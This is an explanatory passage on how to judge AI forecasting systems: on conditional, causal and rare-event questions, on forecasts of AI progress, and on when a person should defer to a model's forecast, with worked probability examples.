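All these contests use questions that resolve within months and have clear answers. Decision-makers often want answers to conditional questions, such as what will happen if a bill passes. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

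Records on conditional questions also build up slowly, because a forecast can be scored only if the condition comes true. If that happens one time in ten, model A would need 280 questions instead of 28.

Causal questions are harder still. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a recession before an election. The opposition wins 80% of the time after a recession and 40% of the time otherwise. The economy is weak the following year 60% of the time after a recession and 10% of the time otherwise, whoever wins. The correct conditional forecasts are a 33% chance of a weak economy if the opposition wins and 16% if it loses. A voter might conclude that the opposition harms the economy, though in this example it has no effect.

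An AI system could separate the two by forecasting the economy for each combination of election result and background conditions. Ten yes/no conditions make 1,024 combinations, far too many for people but manageable for a model. The forecasts are hard to check because only one party takes office. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a free strategy game modeled on *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it out many times to observe that decision's effect directly. The real world is harder to forecast than a game, but Alexander hopes the gap between ordinary and causal forecasts will be similar in both.

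Rare events pose a different problem, because testing forecasts of them takes many more questions. Suppose the base rate is 1%, and a model correctly gives 3% to a fifth of the questions and 0.5% to the rest. Relative to the base rate, these departures are the same as model A's. But the betting test would take about 770 questions instead of 28, because only seven or eight of those 770 events would happen. A good record on elections and interest rates is therefore little evidence that a model can tell a 1% risk of war from a 3% risk.

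A forecaster may have no track record at long horizons. If a system has forecast well three months ahead since 2025, we still can't check its forecasts for 2040. Its skill probably carries over in part, since long-range forecasts also start from base rates and add up evidence, but we don't know how much.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Good forecasting records have clearly failed to carry over to questions about AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks. On the 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress.

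The same thing has happened since. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the one about the equations of fluid flow. Metaculus forecasters had also given a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup.

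One surprise like this proves little, and the misses aren't independent, because faster progress makes all of them more likely. It matters more that they are all in the same direction. People had solved one Millennium Problem in the 26 years since the prizes began, a base rate of about 4% per year. The 5% forecast was close to that, so the forecaster's mistake was to depart too little from the base rate, as in the earlier New York turnout forecast.

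An evaluator who thinks forecasts of AI progress have a special problem, which some experts don't, could fit a separate correction for questions about AI. For example, if past forecasts were too low by 1 on the log-odds scale, the correction would raise a 5% forecast to about 12.5%. But it would rest on little more than one observation, the speed of AI progress over a few years, and it would overshoot if progress slowed.

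### When to defer

Some researchers doubt that AI will become far better than people at forecasting politics. Alexander quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They argue that most of the remaining error is due to chance, and that people are already close to the limit. The results of 2026 fit this view, but they would look the same if AI systems were passing the human level and still improving. Alexander expects the answer to be fairly clear by 2028.

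Good Judgment says people should stay involved, and its own client work always includes them. Human involvement is a sensible precaution against obvious mistakes, but it doesn't necessarily improve the forecast. Most of the bail judges in the earlier study made worse decisions when they overrode an algorithm. An evaluator can test whether human edits help by recording the model's forecast before and after a person changes it, and scoring both versions.

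De Neufville thinks the open question is how much supervision AI forecasters still need. In half an hour, they can do research that would take a person a week, including reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville also points out that a probability alone is of little use to decision-makers, who need to know what would make the event more or less likely. A model can explain this at length, but its explanations are conditional forecasts, for which the record is weakest.

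A person with less information than the model overall may still have a fact that it lacks. Suppose the model gives our bill a 70% chance of passing, and you have just heard privately that the party leader will withdraw support. If that news is a third as common for bills that pass as for bills that fail, the forecast should drop to 44%. Giving the model the news and asking for a new forecast is safer than adjusting the number yourself, because the model may have information about how such withdrawals usually turn out. On the kinds of question where the model has a good record, you have little reason to prefer your own forecast unless you can name a fact that the model lacks.

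Forecasts on other kinds of question are harder to judge. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely it was that the United States and China would agree to a treaty to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centers, and they answered 1% and 2.2%. Alexander rejected the forecasts because the question is so unlike those the systems have been tested on. Alexander, whose political allies are putting money and effort into such a treaty, admitted that rejecting the forecasts was "a bad look".

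The lack of a record is a good reason to distrust the 1%, but it isn't evidence that the treaty is likely. Raising the higher forecast, 2.2%, to even 20% would require evidence that the system had missed, with a likelihood ratio of about 11. Without such evidence, an evaluator who sets the model's forecast aside should go back to the reference forecast, which would probably also be low for a treaty with so few precedents.
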